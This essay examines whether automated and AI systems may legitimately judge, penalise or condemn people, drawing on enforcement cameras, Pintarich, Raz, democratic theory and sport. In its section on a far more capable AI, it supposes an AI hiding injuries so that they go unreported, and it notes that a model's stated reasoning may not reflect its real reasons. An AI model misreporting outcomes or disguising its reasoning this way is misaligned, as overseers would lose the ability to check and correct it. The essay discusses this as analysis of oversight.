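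There is fairly good evidence that speed cameras reduce crashes. In *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (2010), Wilson and colleagues reviewed 35 studies. All 28 that measured crashes found fewer after cameras were installed, with falls of 8 to 49 per cent near the cameras. Authorities often put cameras where crashes have recently been frequent, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

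Red-light cameras have a less clear record. Gallagher and Fisher (2020), in *Criminal Deterrence When There Are Offsetting Risks*, studied what happened in Houston, Texas, after voters had the cameras removed. The cameras seem to have prevented some collisions between crossing cars but caused others, probably because drivers braked suddenly. They had no clear effect on the total number of collisions, so a camera can identify offenders correctly without making a junction safer.

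Cameras also make mistakes. In 2012 a Baltimore camera system issued a speeding ticket for a car that was stopped at a red light, even though a police officer had to approve each ticket. An audit that the Baltimore Sun later obtained found an error rate of more than 10 per cent, while the city had claimed less than 1 per cent. In England, National Highways said in December 2025 that it had found about 2,650 wrongful camera activations since 2021. Some motorway cameras had been slightly out of sync with variable speed limit signs, so a camera could measure a car's speed correctly but compare it with the wrong limit.

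### Official penalties from newer AI systems

Phone-detection cameras are the clearest example of modern AI in official penalties. New South Wales, Australia, introduced them in 2019. A camera photographs the driver through the windscreen, a trained classifier flags images that appear to show a phone, and staff check those images before the state issues a fine. Unlike a speed camera, this system has to identify an object and what the driver is doing with it.

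Queensland's cameras made about 208 million assessments in 2024, leading to roughly 114,000 fines for phone and seatbelt offences, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). If the software wrongly flagged one assessment in 1,000, it would produce about 208,000 false flags, more than the number of fines. As with exam software, a human check is essential because offences are rare.

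The software clears nearly all drivers without human review, and a person decides whether to fine the rest. On the four-level scale, this is level 1 for anyone who receives a penalty. Mistakes that clear a guilty driver may go unnoticed, but they don't punish anyone innocent.

The reviewer also has better evidence than most, because the photograph often shows what happened. Even so, Tim Hansen, a Dutch driver, received a €380 fine after a camera flagged him for using a phone and a person supposedly checked the picture. He said he had been scratching his head and wasn't holding anything. His case, which became public in 2024, shows that a reviewer who expects to see a phone may see one that isn't there.

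The evidence that phone cameras save lives is weaker than the evidence for speed cameras. New South Wales, for example, justified its programme partly with a forecast that the cameras would prevent about 100 fatal and serious crashes over five years.

Older kinds of software sometimes have more authority. In August 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised an automated process that had cancelled the benefits of 964 jobseekers between 2022 and 2024 for failing to meet their obligations. A change in the law had given officials discretion over these cancellations, but the process made them without any official using that discretion. This gave a system that merely followed fixed rules close to level 4 authority, even though the Robodebt scandal was already well known.

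Officials may also use language models to draft letters or summarise evidence, but no government seems to have publicly given one the final say over a penalty.

### Is a computer's output an official decision?

In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An official entered some details into a computer template and sent the resulting letter without reading it. The letter said the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest.

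Pintarich relied on the letter to borrow money from a bank and paid on time. In 2016 the tax office decided to cancel only a very small part of the interest. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains his argument that the tax office had already used its power to cancel the interest and so could not decide again.

The Federal Court of Australia ruled against the taxpayer by two votes to one in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). The majority agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant his payment would settle everything. But they held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The official had sent the letter without reaching any conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision to cancel it. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair but thought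 such cases would be rare.

Justice Duncan Kerr disagreed. He thought the court should ask whether the official was doing his normal job, and whether the world at large would understand the letter as a decision. Otherwise, an agency could disown its letters by pointing to what an official had privately thought. Kerr also doubted that such cases would stay rare, since Australian departments already made decisions in bulk without any human thought.

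Kerr has the better argument about fairness, because Pintarich could not have known how the office had produced the letter. But the majority was reasonably concerned that if every output counted as a binding decision, a template error could cancel a debt that no official had meant to cancel. An agency could deal with that by openly correcting its mistakes and compensating people who had relied on them.

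The Tax Institute (2018) reports that Australia's highest court refused to hear an appeal in October 2018. The case involved a person using a template rather than a fully automated system, and the majority accepted that their two-part test might not suit every issue. But if an automated penalty isn't a decision, it is unclear what its recipient can ask a court to review, and the agency may not have had the power to impose it.

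Parliament can make clear who is responsible for a computer's output by passing a law that treats it as an agency's decision. Kerr cited Australia's business names law as an example. Even with such a law, the agency still needs evidence and a lawful rule. Under the Robodebt declarations of 2021, the government had not validly decided that people owed money, because it had relied solely on averaging their income, without other evidence that the income was steady.

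### When programmers make the rules

Pintarich's letter affected one taxpayer, but in other systems a programmer's choice can change the law in practice for thousands of people. The legal scholar Danielle Citron argues in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that this amounts to making new rules without the procedure the law requires.

Under American administrative law, an agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, and explain the final version before adopting it. When the agency applies a rule to someone, that person is entitled to notice and a chance to be heard. Citron argues that automated systems make rules and apply them at the same time, often without either set of safeguards.

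Her main example is Colorado's benefits system. Between 2004 and 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied health coverage to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that did not exist in law. Another stopped food assistance for people with past drug problems, contrary to state law. Some errors granted benefits instead, such as food assistance for students who did not qualify. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, and staff had to enter fictitious data to get around its mistakes.

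Citron argues that a bug can count as a rule even though nobody meant to adopt it, because courts look at what an agency does. In one case, an agency had followed a supposedly non-binding policy in about 292 of 300 cases, and a court held that it had adopted a rule. Code that an agency applies every time looks even more like a rule.

This is persuasive about how people experience the system, but public comment would not have solved Colorado's problem. The code often misapplied published rules that were correct, so the state needed people to test the code against the law. Public comment would have been more useful for Robodebt, where averaging was a deliberate choice and many outsiders could have explained why it would fail.

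Citron also explains why hearings are a weak remedy. Hearing officers may assume that the computer is right, and the person appealing rarely has the means to show otherwise. American courts decide how much procedure someone is owed by weighing the cost of extra safeguards against their likely benefit. Hiring an expert to examine the code is far too expensive to justify for one person's food assistance, but finding one bad rule could help thousands. Citron therefore wants agencies to investigate their own systems more actively and to keep records of which rules and facts led to each decision. These records would also make a right to human review more useful.

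Language models would complicate this remedy. Colorado's officials could list the incorrect rules and correct them one by one. If an agency asked a language model to decide whether someone had a "reasonable excuse" for missing an appointment, there might be no line of code defining the phrase. The agency would have to infer the rule from the model's decisions, for example by testing the model on thousands of invented cases that varied only one detail. It would have to repeat this whenever it replaced the model, because a new version might accept a late bus as an excuse where the old one did not.

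## Does judging more accurately give an AI the right to judge?

Robodebt and MiDAS were wrong so often that their error rates alone were reason to condemn them. It is harder to object to a system that judges people more accurately than the officials it replaces.

Some AI systems may judge more accurately than people. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on bail cases from New York City and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. It could have reduced missed court dates by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42 per cent fewer people without more missed court dates. But one study, which Rost recounts in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), found that the risk-assessment tool COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers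 who had very little information.

Besides accuracy, AI offers the speed and consistency that appeal to employers, which would be just as useful in a court or a tax office. Software can't be bribed, although the person who maintains it could be. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher discusses an argument that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious prejudice. He doesn't fully endorse it, because programmers can build the same prejudice into the software.

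### Authority as a service

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He proposes the "service conception", which holds that authority has to benefit the people under it. Its central claim, the normal justification thesis, is that someone has legitimate authority over you if you would act more in line with the reasons you already have by following their directives than by relying on your own judgement.

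An AI on a building site might monitor the wind, the cranes and the scaffolding. It could correct workers by ordering them off the scaffolding, and sanction them by suspending them for a day if they break a safety rule. *The Service Conception* sets out three conditions for authority of this kind, and Placani examines a fourth in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*.

| Condition | What it requires | Does the AI meet it? |
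|---|---|---|
| Normal justification | People act better on their own reasons by obeying | Yes, if it judges danger better than the workers do |
| Dependence | Directives rest on reasons that apply to those people | Yes, if it acts on safety; no, if it clears the scaffolding to suit the builder's schedule |
| Independence | Acting correctly matters more here than deciding for oneself | Yes for scaffolding in a storm; no for how workers spend their evenings |
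| Knowability | People can form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate | Only if workers can check its record |

Authority also has practical requirements. According to *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), an authority must be able to communicate its directives, and people must be able to tell what it has ordered without reopening the question of what they ought to do. "Come down now" meets the second requirement, but "act responsibly" doesn't, because people would have to decide what they ought to do before they knew what they had been ordered to do.

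If the AI meets all these conditions, its order replaces the worker's own judgement instead of being one more thing to weigh. A worker who obeys only when he already agrees gets no benefit from the AI's better judgement. If he misjudges the wind five times as often as the AI does, he will usually be wrong when they disagree.

So the service conception can support an AI's authority to correct people, but it gives less support to sanctions. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. An AI that reliably notices unclipped harnesses is a theoretical authority on harnesses. The site manager should probably believe the AI, but it doesn't follow that the AI may suspend anyone.

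The suspended worker also knows better than the AI whether he unclipped his harness. In his 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz allows that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs, and an innocent worker seems to be in a similar position. He may still have reason to accept the ruling, because everyone on a site is worse off when people judge their own cases. But that reason applies to any fair way of settling disputes, including one run by people.

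### Being right and being in charge

In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) imagine that you are much better with money than a friend who spends impulsively. You would make better decisions about the friend's finances, but that doesn't entitle you to make them. The philosopher David Estlund calls the belief that it does the "expert/boss fallacy".

An instrumentalist, who judges authority by its results, can answer that the friend's money is the friend's own business, and that Raz's independence condition already covers such cases. Nobody has a similar claim to judge their own speeding, so somebody else has to, and a less accurate judge will punish more innocent people. If human supervisors wrongly suspend 50 workers a year and the AI would wrongly suspend 20, keeping the humans means that 30 more innocent people lose a day's pay each year.

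Greater accuracy is a good argument for giving an AI the authority to judge, but someone still has to decide to delegate that authority. A law professor in the public gallery can't reverse a judge's ruling, even if she understands the law better than the judge. Someone with the power to appoint judges would have to appoint her first.

The argument about innocent people still matters when nobody has made that decision properly. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that a good purpose can justify a particular use of illegitimate power. The apartheid government of South Africa was illegitimate, but it was still right to enforce the law against murder.

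Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, thinks an accurate AI could wrong people even if somebody had properly authorised it. She argues that a person facing life in prison deserves a decision by someone who appreciates what that means for a human life, even if experts agree that the AI reached the right verdict. Many defendants might prefer the machine if it were less likely to convict them wrongly. Susienka claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and her argument has little force against a one-day suspension. (Whether a machine has the standing to blame anyone is a separate question.)

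### Who authorised the machine?

Democratic theorists object to judging authority by its results alone. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture what makes a democratic government legitimate. A law can bind people who voted against it, even if an expert could have written a better one, because everyone had a say in making it.

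Stone and Mittelstadt compare three ways of authorising automated decisions. They think consent works, at best, only when little is at stake, because a defendant can't choose a court that doesn't use risk scores, and few people understand the software well enough to agree to it. Another approach, public reason, requires justifications that all reasonable people could accept. Such justifications are hard to find for detailed questions, such as how many harmless defendants a court may detain to stop one who is dangerous.

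Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, under which citizens have equal influence over who gets power and what limits apply. Voters wouldn't need to inspect code, just as Parliament can set the conditions under which insurers operate without calculating anyone's premium. Real democracies fall short of equal influence, but they think even imperfect authorisation can provide some legitimacy.

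The instrumentalist can accept all this and ask parliament to authorise the more accurate tool. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Engel (2026) explains that German law requires a statute to explicitly authorise any interference with freedom or property, and that officials who exercise public power must owe their appointment, at least indirectly, to parliament. Private bodies may sometimes exercise this power instead, but only with a special justification, such as superior expertise. An AI's accuracy might help justify an exception, but parliament would still have to make it.

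### Power that was legitimate until someone automated it

Stone and Mittelstadt think an existing power, such as a company's lawful power to dismiss staff, doesn't need new approval just because a computer is involved. But they think new approval is necessary if automation changes who holds the power or what kind of power it is. COMPAS changed both, because it gave its developer, Northpointe, influence over detention and gave judges a new and opaque basis for their decisions.

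The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich reportedly disagrees because he thinks AI mostly works inside systems that are already coercive and doesn't make them more so. An instrumentalist could add that police forces have long relied on breathalysers from private manufacturers.

The breathalyser suggests a distinction between measuring conduct and setting the standard for it. Its manufacturer decides how to measure alcohol, but the law sets the limit for drivers. Northpointe, however, had to choose what counted as a fair score. On the building site, a supplier that only measures the wind gains little power over the workers, but one that decides what counts as "reckless" writes part of the rules. The builder's own power also changes if an AI watches everyone all day instead of a foreman walking round twice a day.

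### Do people need to understand the decision?

Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it reduces both participation and understanding.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is space, so very different products end up side by side. The method saves time and reduces waste, but workers can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher worries that public decisions could become similarly hard for people to follow. He argues that if a program picks out likely tax evaders, citizens need to be able to examine and question the factors it uses, not just know that it is being used.

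He doesn't conclude that people should get rid of such systems, because better tax collection pays for public services. But he is pessimistic about keeping the benefits without losing participation.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. The powerful therefore owe explanations to the whole community, including people the system has never judged.

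Some explanations can increase the power of the people who give them. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk considers counterfactual explanations, which tell people what they would have to change to get a different result. She imagines a child protection system that tells parents they could regain custody if they gave up alcohol or moved house. The parents know how to get their child back, but they can't tell whether the advice makes sense and can hardly refuse it. Pamuk would rather have officials justify the system as a whole, including how it distributes benefits and burdens and who is responsible for that.

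Instrumentalists reply that human officials are opaque too. A judge may not realise that a defendant's accent affected the sentence, and may write the reasons after making up their mind. An auditor can test software for this effect by giving it the same case twice and changing only the accent. Caputo (2025) says in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that algorithms are often easier than people to explain and correct. Volkov (2025) adds in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them. He doubts that these duties apply to algorithms as they do to human rulers.

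These replies weaken the claim that opacity alone makes a decision illegitimate. But the people who deploy an algorithm still have duties, and they often choose to keep it opaque. COMPAS, for example, is a fairly simple statistical model, but its developer kept it secret by claiming trade secret protection. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS in sentencing, with written warnings about its limitations, but not to let it determine the sentence.

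### Living under a benevolent master

The republican philosopher Philip Pettit, as Rost explains, holds that people are free only if nobody has the uncontrolled capacity to interfere with them arbitrarily. Someone with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. On this view, a perfectly accurate AI supervisor could still dominate workers if they had no effective way to contest what it did.

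Software with published rules is much less arbitrary than a foreman who is having a bad day, but its builder can change the rules overnight. The rules protect workers from domination only if they also bind the builder, for example through a law or an agreement with the workers' union.

### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated power to agencies that know more than they do. Administrative law consists of the rules that keep these agencies under control, and Caputo uses American examples to work out when AI systems should help govern AI. Most of these rules also make sense for an AI that enforces rules against people.

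Congress has to be very explicit when it delegates decisions on "major questions". A builder could similarly let the AI suspend workers for a day but not dismiss them. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of the laws that empower them. An AI shouldn't have the final say on the extent of its own authority either.

The delegation must set a standard, an "intelligible principle" that guides the agency. "Suspend anyone who unclips a harness above two metres" is clear guidance, while "Keep the site safe" leaves the AI to invent most of the rules.

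An agency has to give its real reasons for a decision, not plausible ones it thought of later. This is a problem for language models, which can write a plausible justification for almost anything. Caputo hopes that monitoring a model's written reasoning and studying its internal workings could eventually give people more assurance about its reasons than they get from human agencies. But the written reasoning helps only if it reflects how the model reached its decision.

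A court that can't judge the science can still check whether an agency considered the evidence. Public comments on new rules also help, because the people affected often know things the agency doesn't. Workers could tell the builder, for instance, that the harness clips jam in frost.

Congress can take back power it has delegated. A builder can likewise switch off an AI that enforces site safety, but if the builder has already dismissed its safety officers, it may have to close the site while it hires new ones. To keep the power to revoke the delegation, the builder needs to keep enough people who can do the job.

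Valve's anti-cheat system would pass on limits, standard and revocation but fail on reasons and review, and greater accuracy would not fix either.

### If the AI is far more capable than its overseers

These safeguards work even though agencies know more than legislatures, because the gap in knowledge is limited. Most politicians can't follow a central bank's economic models, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the governor and eventually appoint a new one. If one of these checks is weak, the others can compensate.

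Rost argues that these checks would stop working with an AI vastly more capable than any human institution. Each check depends on the overseers' ability to judge the AI's performance for themselves, so all of them would weaken together if the overseers lost that ability. Even a good record might then mean little. If reported injuries on the building site fell by half, the AI might have made the site safer or found a way to make injuries go unreported, and it could be the only one able to tell which.

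Rost distinguishes opacity, which better tools might fix, from reasoning that people couldn't follow even with full access to it. Such reasoning would undermine Raz's theory as well as democratic ones, because people can't know that an authority serves them if they can't assess its record.

Rost's conclusion about a hypothetical superintelligence may be too pessimistic for many kinds of enforcement. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. An AI might trace a tax fraud through 40 companies, which no investigator could have managed, and then produce the bank transfers for an ordinary auditor to verify one by one. Oversight is unlikely to work if the AI punishes people based on a prediction that nobody else can reproduce, but it is much more likely to work if the AI has to prove its case with evidence that people can check.

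### Tennis and baseball

Machines already overrule officials in professional sport, and most players and fans accept it. From 2006, major tennis tournaments let players challenge a line judge's call using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs the path of the ball. In 2025, Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic calls.

Major League Baseball introduced a more limited system for the 2026 season. A human umpire still judges whether each pitch passed through the strike zone, the area in which a pitch counts against a batter who doesn't swing. The batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call, and the final call is then based on camera tracking. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps those it wins. When the league tested the system in spring 2025, players challenged about four calls a game and won slightly more than half of those challenges.

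Both systems do well on Raz's conditions. The players want correct calls, cameras locate the ball more accurately than people do, and anyone can compare the results with a television replay. Few players could explain how the cameras track the ball, but everyone understands what "out" means. Danaher's demand for more detailed understanding seems too strong for cases like this, where the question is simple and the machine treats both sides alike.

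Baseball also had to decide who could authorise the machine. The rule book describes the strike zone by the batter's knees and shoulders, and umpires had always interpreted that description for themselves. The cameras needed exact limits, so the league set the top of the zone at 53.5 per cent of the batter's height and the bottom at 27 per cent. Automation changed the rule as well as its enforcement. A committee of six owners, four players and an umpire approved the system, and the league chose challenges over fully automated calls partly because players strongly preferred them.

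Electronic line calling can fail too. At Wimbledon in 2025, an operator accidentally switched off part of the system during a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal. Kartal hit a ball long, which should have given Pavlyuchenkova the game, but the system made no call. There were no line judges to ask, so the umpire had the point replayed, and Kartal went on to win the game. The organisers apologised and removed the operators' ability to turn off the tracking.

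Machine review can also change how people judge. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) found in *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* that tennis umpires made fewer mistakes overall once Hawk-Eye could overrule them. But they became more inclined to call balls in, so they more often missed balls that were out. The researchers attribute this shift to the discomfort of being overruled.

Sport offers only limited support for letting AI sanction people. A line call settles a question of fact and decides a point, but it doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. When a tennis player smashes a racket or swears at an official, a human umpire still decides the penalty.

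### What people consider fair

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, describes two experiments in which people rated the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. They thought the human judge was fairer. The gap shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and a decision they could understand. In some comparisons, an AI judge that provided these seemed no less fair than a human judge who did not.

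People's doubts about the AI had more to do with its accuracy and thoroughness than with whether it would listen, which suggests their opposition could fade as AI improves. But the participants were reading about other people's cases, and they might feel differently if a machine were deciding their own.

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) tested a wider range of decision-makers in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*. They showed American Facebook users realistic moderation decisions, each attributed to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants rated expert panels as more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with a decision affected their ratings more than who had made it.

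A tax experiment that Engel describes points in the same direction, though it didn't involve AI. Participants earned money, owed 30 per cent of it in tax, and could pay for more influence over which charity received the tax. They were willing to pay, and those with more influence evaded less tax. Most participants expected others to choose charities they liked too, and Engel and his colleagues concluded that people wanted influence mainly to get the result they preferred, rather than because they valued democratic participation.

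*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses "legitimacy" in Weber's sense of public acceptance and points out that people may resist even a well-designed system if they don't recognise its right to govern. An agency that ignores this may get no cooperation.

But people can accept an authority by mistake. Stone and Mittelstadt mention that Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct became public. They think people are especially likely to misjudge automated systems, because software seems objective, its workings are often secret, and people stop questioning things they use every day. Hawk-Eye shows viewers a ball landing at one exact spot, but in 2008 the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans pointed out that its average error was then about 3.6 millimetres, and argued that broadcasters should show the uncertainty.

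The experiments might help a company make an illegitimate system look fair. If people trust an AI judge more after a hearing, the company could add a hearing that never changes the result. A survey of user satisfaction wouldn't reveal this, but counting how many decisions changed after a hearing might.

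## Can a machine blame or punish anyone?

A court that jails a burglar imposes a burden and also condemns the burglary. AI systems can clearly impose burdens, as Valve's anti-cheat system (VAC) does when it bans a player, but it is less clear that they can condemn anyone. Some well-known theories of punishment and blame imply that AI systems can't, however accurate the systems are and whoever authorised them.

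### What punishment adds to a cost

Primoratz (1989), in *Punishment as Language*, retells an argument by the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen. Stephen argued that the prospect of six months in jail deters a thief more than would an illness that caused the same confinement, inconvenience and expense, because the illness brings no disgrace.

In 1965 the philosopher Joel Feinberg made this difference part of the definition of punishment. On his expressive theory, punishment is hard treatment that by convention expresses resentment, indignation and disapproval. These attitudes may be the punisher's own or those of the people in whose name the punisher acts. Feinberg calls a sanction without this message a mere penalty, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* lists parking tickets, demotions and failed exams as his examples.

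Feinberg thought punishment serves several functions only because it condemns. When the state punishes a police officer for beating a prisoner, it disowns the beating, refuses to go along with it, upholds the law he broke and clears colleagues who might have come under suspicion. Primoratz points out that this explains what punishment is but doesn't show that it is justified.

The distinction between penalties and punishments doesn't exactly match the distinction between fines and prison. A philosophy class at Pomona College noted that people strongly resent drivers who park in disabled bays or speed dangerously, although the usual sanction is a fine. So a €100 fine might be a penalty for overstaying at a meter but a punishment for parking in a disabled bay.

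The encyclopedia article *Punishment* adds that a punisher must be able to harm someone consciously, on account of a wrong, which people can do and hurricanes can't. Being punished requires less, so small children and some animals have enough self-control to be punished but can't punish anyone themselves.

Whether software can express condemnation depends partly on what "express" means. Chau (2016), in *Bennett's Expressive Justification of Punishment*, distinguishes communicative, motivational and symbolic expression. A notice closing an account for "child exploitation" certainly communicates condemnation, and the closure may symbolise it. But in the motivational sense, expressing an attitude means acting out of it, as when someone shouts in anger, so somebody has to have the attitude.

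### Resentment and indignation

P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* starts from how much people care about each other's intentions. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way you won't resent the accident. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude and forgiveness reactive attitudes. They are responses to the good or ill will people show us, and they reflect a demand that people treat us with some regard.

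Excuses can affect these attitudes in two ways. "He didn't know" or "he was pushed" means that the act showed no ill will, but he is still someone we can hold responsible. "He's only a child" is a reason not to feel ordinary resentment toward him. We then tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude and think about how to manage, treat or train him. We can negotiate with someone we see entirely in this way, but we can only pretend to reason with him.

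A judge is rarely the victim, so the relevant attitude is usually indignation, a response to ill will shown towards someone else. Pamela Hieronymi's *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* describes indignation as the impersonal counterpart of resentment.

Much enforcement software doesn't need any of this. A spam filter only has to reduce spam, whether the sender is a crook or has a virus on their computer. A language model might be quite good at sorting excuses, such as telling a student who lost track of a source from one who disguised her copying, but recognising ill will is different from being indignant about it.

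### The standing to make demands

Suppose someone is standing on your foot. *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (Darwall 2007) describes two ways of giving him a reason to move. You could let him see that you are in pain, even just by wincing, which would give anyone else who could help the same reason to do so. Or you could demand that he get off. To accept your demand as valid, he must accept that you have the authority to make it and that you may complain if he stays where he is. This authority to make demands of people and hold them to account is called standing.

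Some requirements exist without anyone having the standing to enforce them. Nobody should believe a contradiction, but a stranger on a train has no standing to demand that you revise your beliefs. Darwall thinks the two of you would first need a shared undertaking, such as trying to solve a problem together. An AI might be in the stranger's position on moral questions. It could correctly tell a student that she had cheated without having the standing to hold her accountable.

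Darwall argues that legal sanctions are more than justified threats because they hold people responsible for a duty. A boxer respects an opponent's left jab without feeling any duty to obey it. Users who avoid certain words because a filter will delete their posts may respect the filter in the same way.

People can also lose their standing to blame others. We object to blame from hypocrites, accomplices and people whose business it isn't. An AI has never cheated in an exam, but its principal may have a worse record. For example, a university that secretly uses a chatbot to write feedback has little standing to condemn students for using one to write essays.

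### The argument that an AI cannot punish

None of these philosophers was writing about AI in the works above, but their ideas can be combined into an argument:

1. To punish people is to condemn them for a wrong as well as to impose a cost on them.
2. To condemn people is to hold them to a demand, which requires standing.
3. Only those who are answerable for their own conduct have that standing.
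4. AI systems are not answerable for their conduct.
5. Therefore AI systems cannot punish anyone.

Premise 1 is largely a matter of definition. Skillen, in *How to Say Things with Walls*, accepts that "expression" captures much of what lies behind punishment but thinks the word conflates several things. Someone who calls every burden imposed for wrongdoing a punishment can say that AI systems punish people all the time, but whether they can condemn anyone would still be an open question.

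The claim that condemnation requires standing is more doubtful. On cognitive theories, blame is simply a judgement. In one version described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, blaming someone means judging that they have a mark against them in a moral ledger. Keeping such a ledger requires accuracy rather than standing, so perhaps an AI could do it. In Hieronymi's version, blame is the judgement that someone has shown ill will, and it has force because we care what other people think of us, which makes it harder to see how a classifier could blame anyone. A student whom a classifier accuses of cheating probably doesn't care about its opinion of her, but she cares very much whether her university accepts the accusation.

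Darwall's account of morality supports the premise that only answerable beings have standing. A review of his book *The Second-Person Standpoint* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that each of us also makes moral demands of ourselves, so they don't come from an alien authority. The online essay *AI and the Second-Person Standpoint* applies this account to AI and emphasises that such demands depend on people acknowledging each other's standing. That standing doesn't have to be equal, since Darwall also recognises the authority to give orders within a military chain of command. A sergeant can reprimand a private who may not reprimand him back, but the sergeant is still answerable to his own superiors.

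Philosophers most directly dispute the premise that AI systems aren't answerable. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that AI systems can be blameworthy because their behaviour can show "quality of will". If that is right, an AI might be less of an outsider to the practice of blame. That wouldn't show that an AI can punish, since even small children can deserve some blame without being able to punish anyone.

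By contrast, Wasserziehr argues in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes* that AI cannot be morally responsible, and that treating it as if it were makes it easier for its creators to dodge responsibility. The same danger exists when the AI does the blaming, because a company could attribute a false accusation to a machine that nobody can sue or shame. A language model will readily apologise, but it loses nothing by apologising, and engineers can retrain it without anyone taking responsibility for the mistake.

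Philosophers seem to have written much less about whether AI can blame people than about whether people can blame AI, so the argument above hasn't had much direct criticism. That argument looks fairly strong against the idea that a present-day AI could punish people on its own account. But few principals would claim this, and they would say instead that they are the ones punishing and the AI works for them.

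### Is the AI only the messenger?

On one view, when an AI sanctions someone, its principal does the condemning and the AI delivers the message. Similarly, when a printer produces a parking fine, it is the council that blames the driver, if anyone does.

That is convincing when a person has already judged the case, as when staff in New South Wales check a photograph before the state fines a driver for using a phone. It is also convincing when lawmakers have settled everything important in advance. If the law sets a fine of €50 for parking in a bus lane, the software only has to identify the car. A human judge who had to impose the same fine would also be expressing the law's disapproval, even if she privately thought the amount was silly.

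It works less well when the AI also judges the case. Suppose a university lets a language model decide which students have been dishonest, and a dean signs the letters without reading the files. If a student asks the dean why he thinks she lied, he can honestly reply only that he has no opinion about her, but that the system is usually right. He can defend using the system, but nobody at the university has concluded that she lied, so it is hard to say whose condemnation she has received. The majority in *Pintarich* reasoned similarly about the tax office's unread letter.

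The university could point out that institutions often condemn people through someone who disagrees. The chair of a disciplinary panel may vote to acquit, be outvoted and still have to announce the guilty verdict. So the messenger doesn't have to share the judgement, but the other panel members did reach it.

A better reply is that the university chose the standard, tested the model and stands behind its findings, and perhaps an institution can't believe anything in a stronger sense than that. Students and employers will treat the letter as the university's condemnation, so by Feinberg's convention it probably is one. But this makes the dean's position worse, because the student suffers the full disgrace of a finding of dishonesty and nobody at the university can say why it is true of her.

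The reply that the AI is only a messenger is weaker the more moral judgement the AI has to make itself. An AI that reports a car parked in a bus lane has almost nothing to decide, but one that calls a student dishonest has to judge what the student knew and intended. State punishment raises a further problem when a private company builds the system. A court condemns on the public's behalf, and a supplier such as Northpointe has no standing to do that unless public officials closely control the standards in its software.

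The university can solve the problem by having a reviewer examine the evidence, reach a conclusion and explain it to the student. The AI could still find the evidence. If the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, the university could require both to agree before finding a student guilty. Fewer innocent students would then be found guilty, but more guilty ones would go unpunished.

### Should those who judge be liable to judgment?

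In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend human judges without relying on a theory of blame. A common argument for keeping people involved is that they notice disastrous errors that machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson found this plausible at the time but expected the argument to weaken as machines improved.

They argue instead that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves, which they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a neighbour of drunk driving could be the defendant next year, under the same law and before a similar jury. The thought "there but for the grace of God go I" is supposed to make judgment a form of self-rule. Their main example is the criminal jury, although they accept that role-reversibility was not, in any strong sense, the historical reason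 for juries. They conclude that courts will be ready for robot judges when there are robot defendants.

One objection to letting an AI blame or punish people is that no court can put it on trial, so it faces no penalty under the rules it applies. This objection could hold even if the AI had feelings and understood blame perfectly.

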